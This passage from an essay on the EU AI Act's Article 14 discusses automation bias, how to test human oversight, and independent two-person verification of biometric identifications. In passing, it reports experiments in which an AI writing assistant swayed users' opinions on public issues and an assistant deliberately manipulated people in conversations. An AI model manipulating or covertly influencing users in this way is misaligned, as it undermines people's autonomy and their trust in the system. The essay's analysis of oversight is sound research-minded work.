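However, none of these experiments tested what Article 14 requires. The writing assistant influenced opinions on public issues, so there was no wrong output to catch, and the participants were not professionals with a duty to oversee it. The barking dog experiment dealt with deliberate manipulation in conversations about hotels and presentations. Neither Skitka nor Mosier included a comparison group unaware that the aid could fail, so awareness may have prevented some errors in their experiments. A fair test would train people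 who already oversee such a system, remind them regularly, and compare their errors several months later with those of untrained colleagues.

The article also doesn't limit providers to warnings. They could meet part of the duty by adding forcing steps or making outputs easier to check. They could then test the result by measuring how many wrong outputs the intended users follow and how many right ones they reject. A poster about automation bias would be easier to produce, but it wouldn't give a regulator any evidence that oversight had improved.

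Article 14 goes further for some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With certain exceptions, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because Skitka's pairs made as many errors as people working alone. Even two people who never speak to each other are not fully independent if both start from the system's answer. They would check it better if each compared the images before seeing which match the system had proposed.
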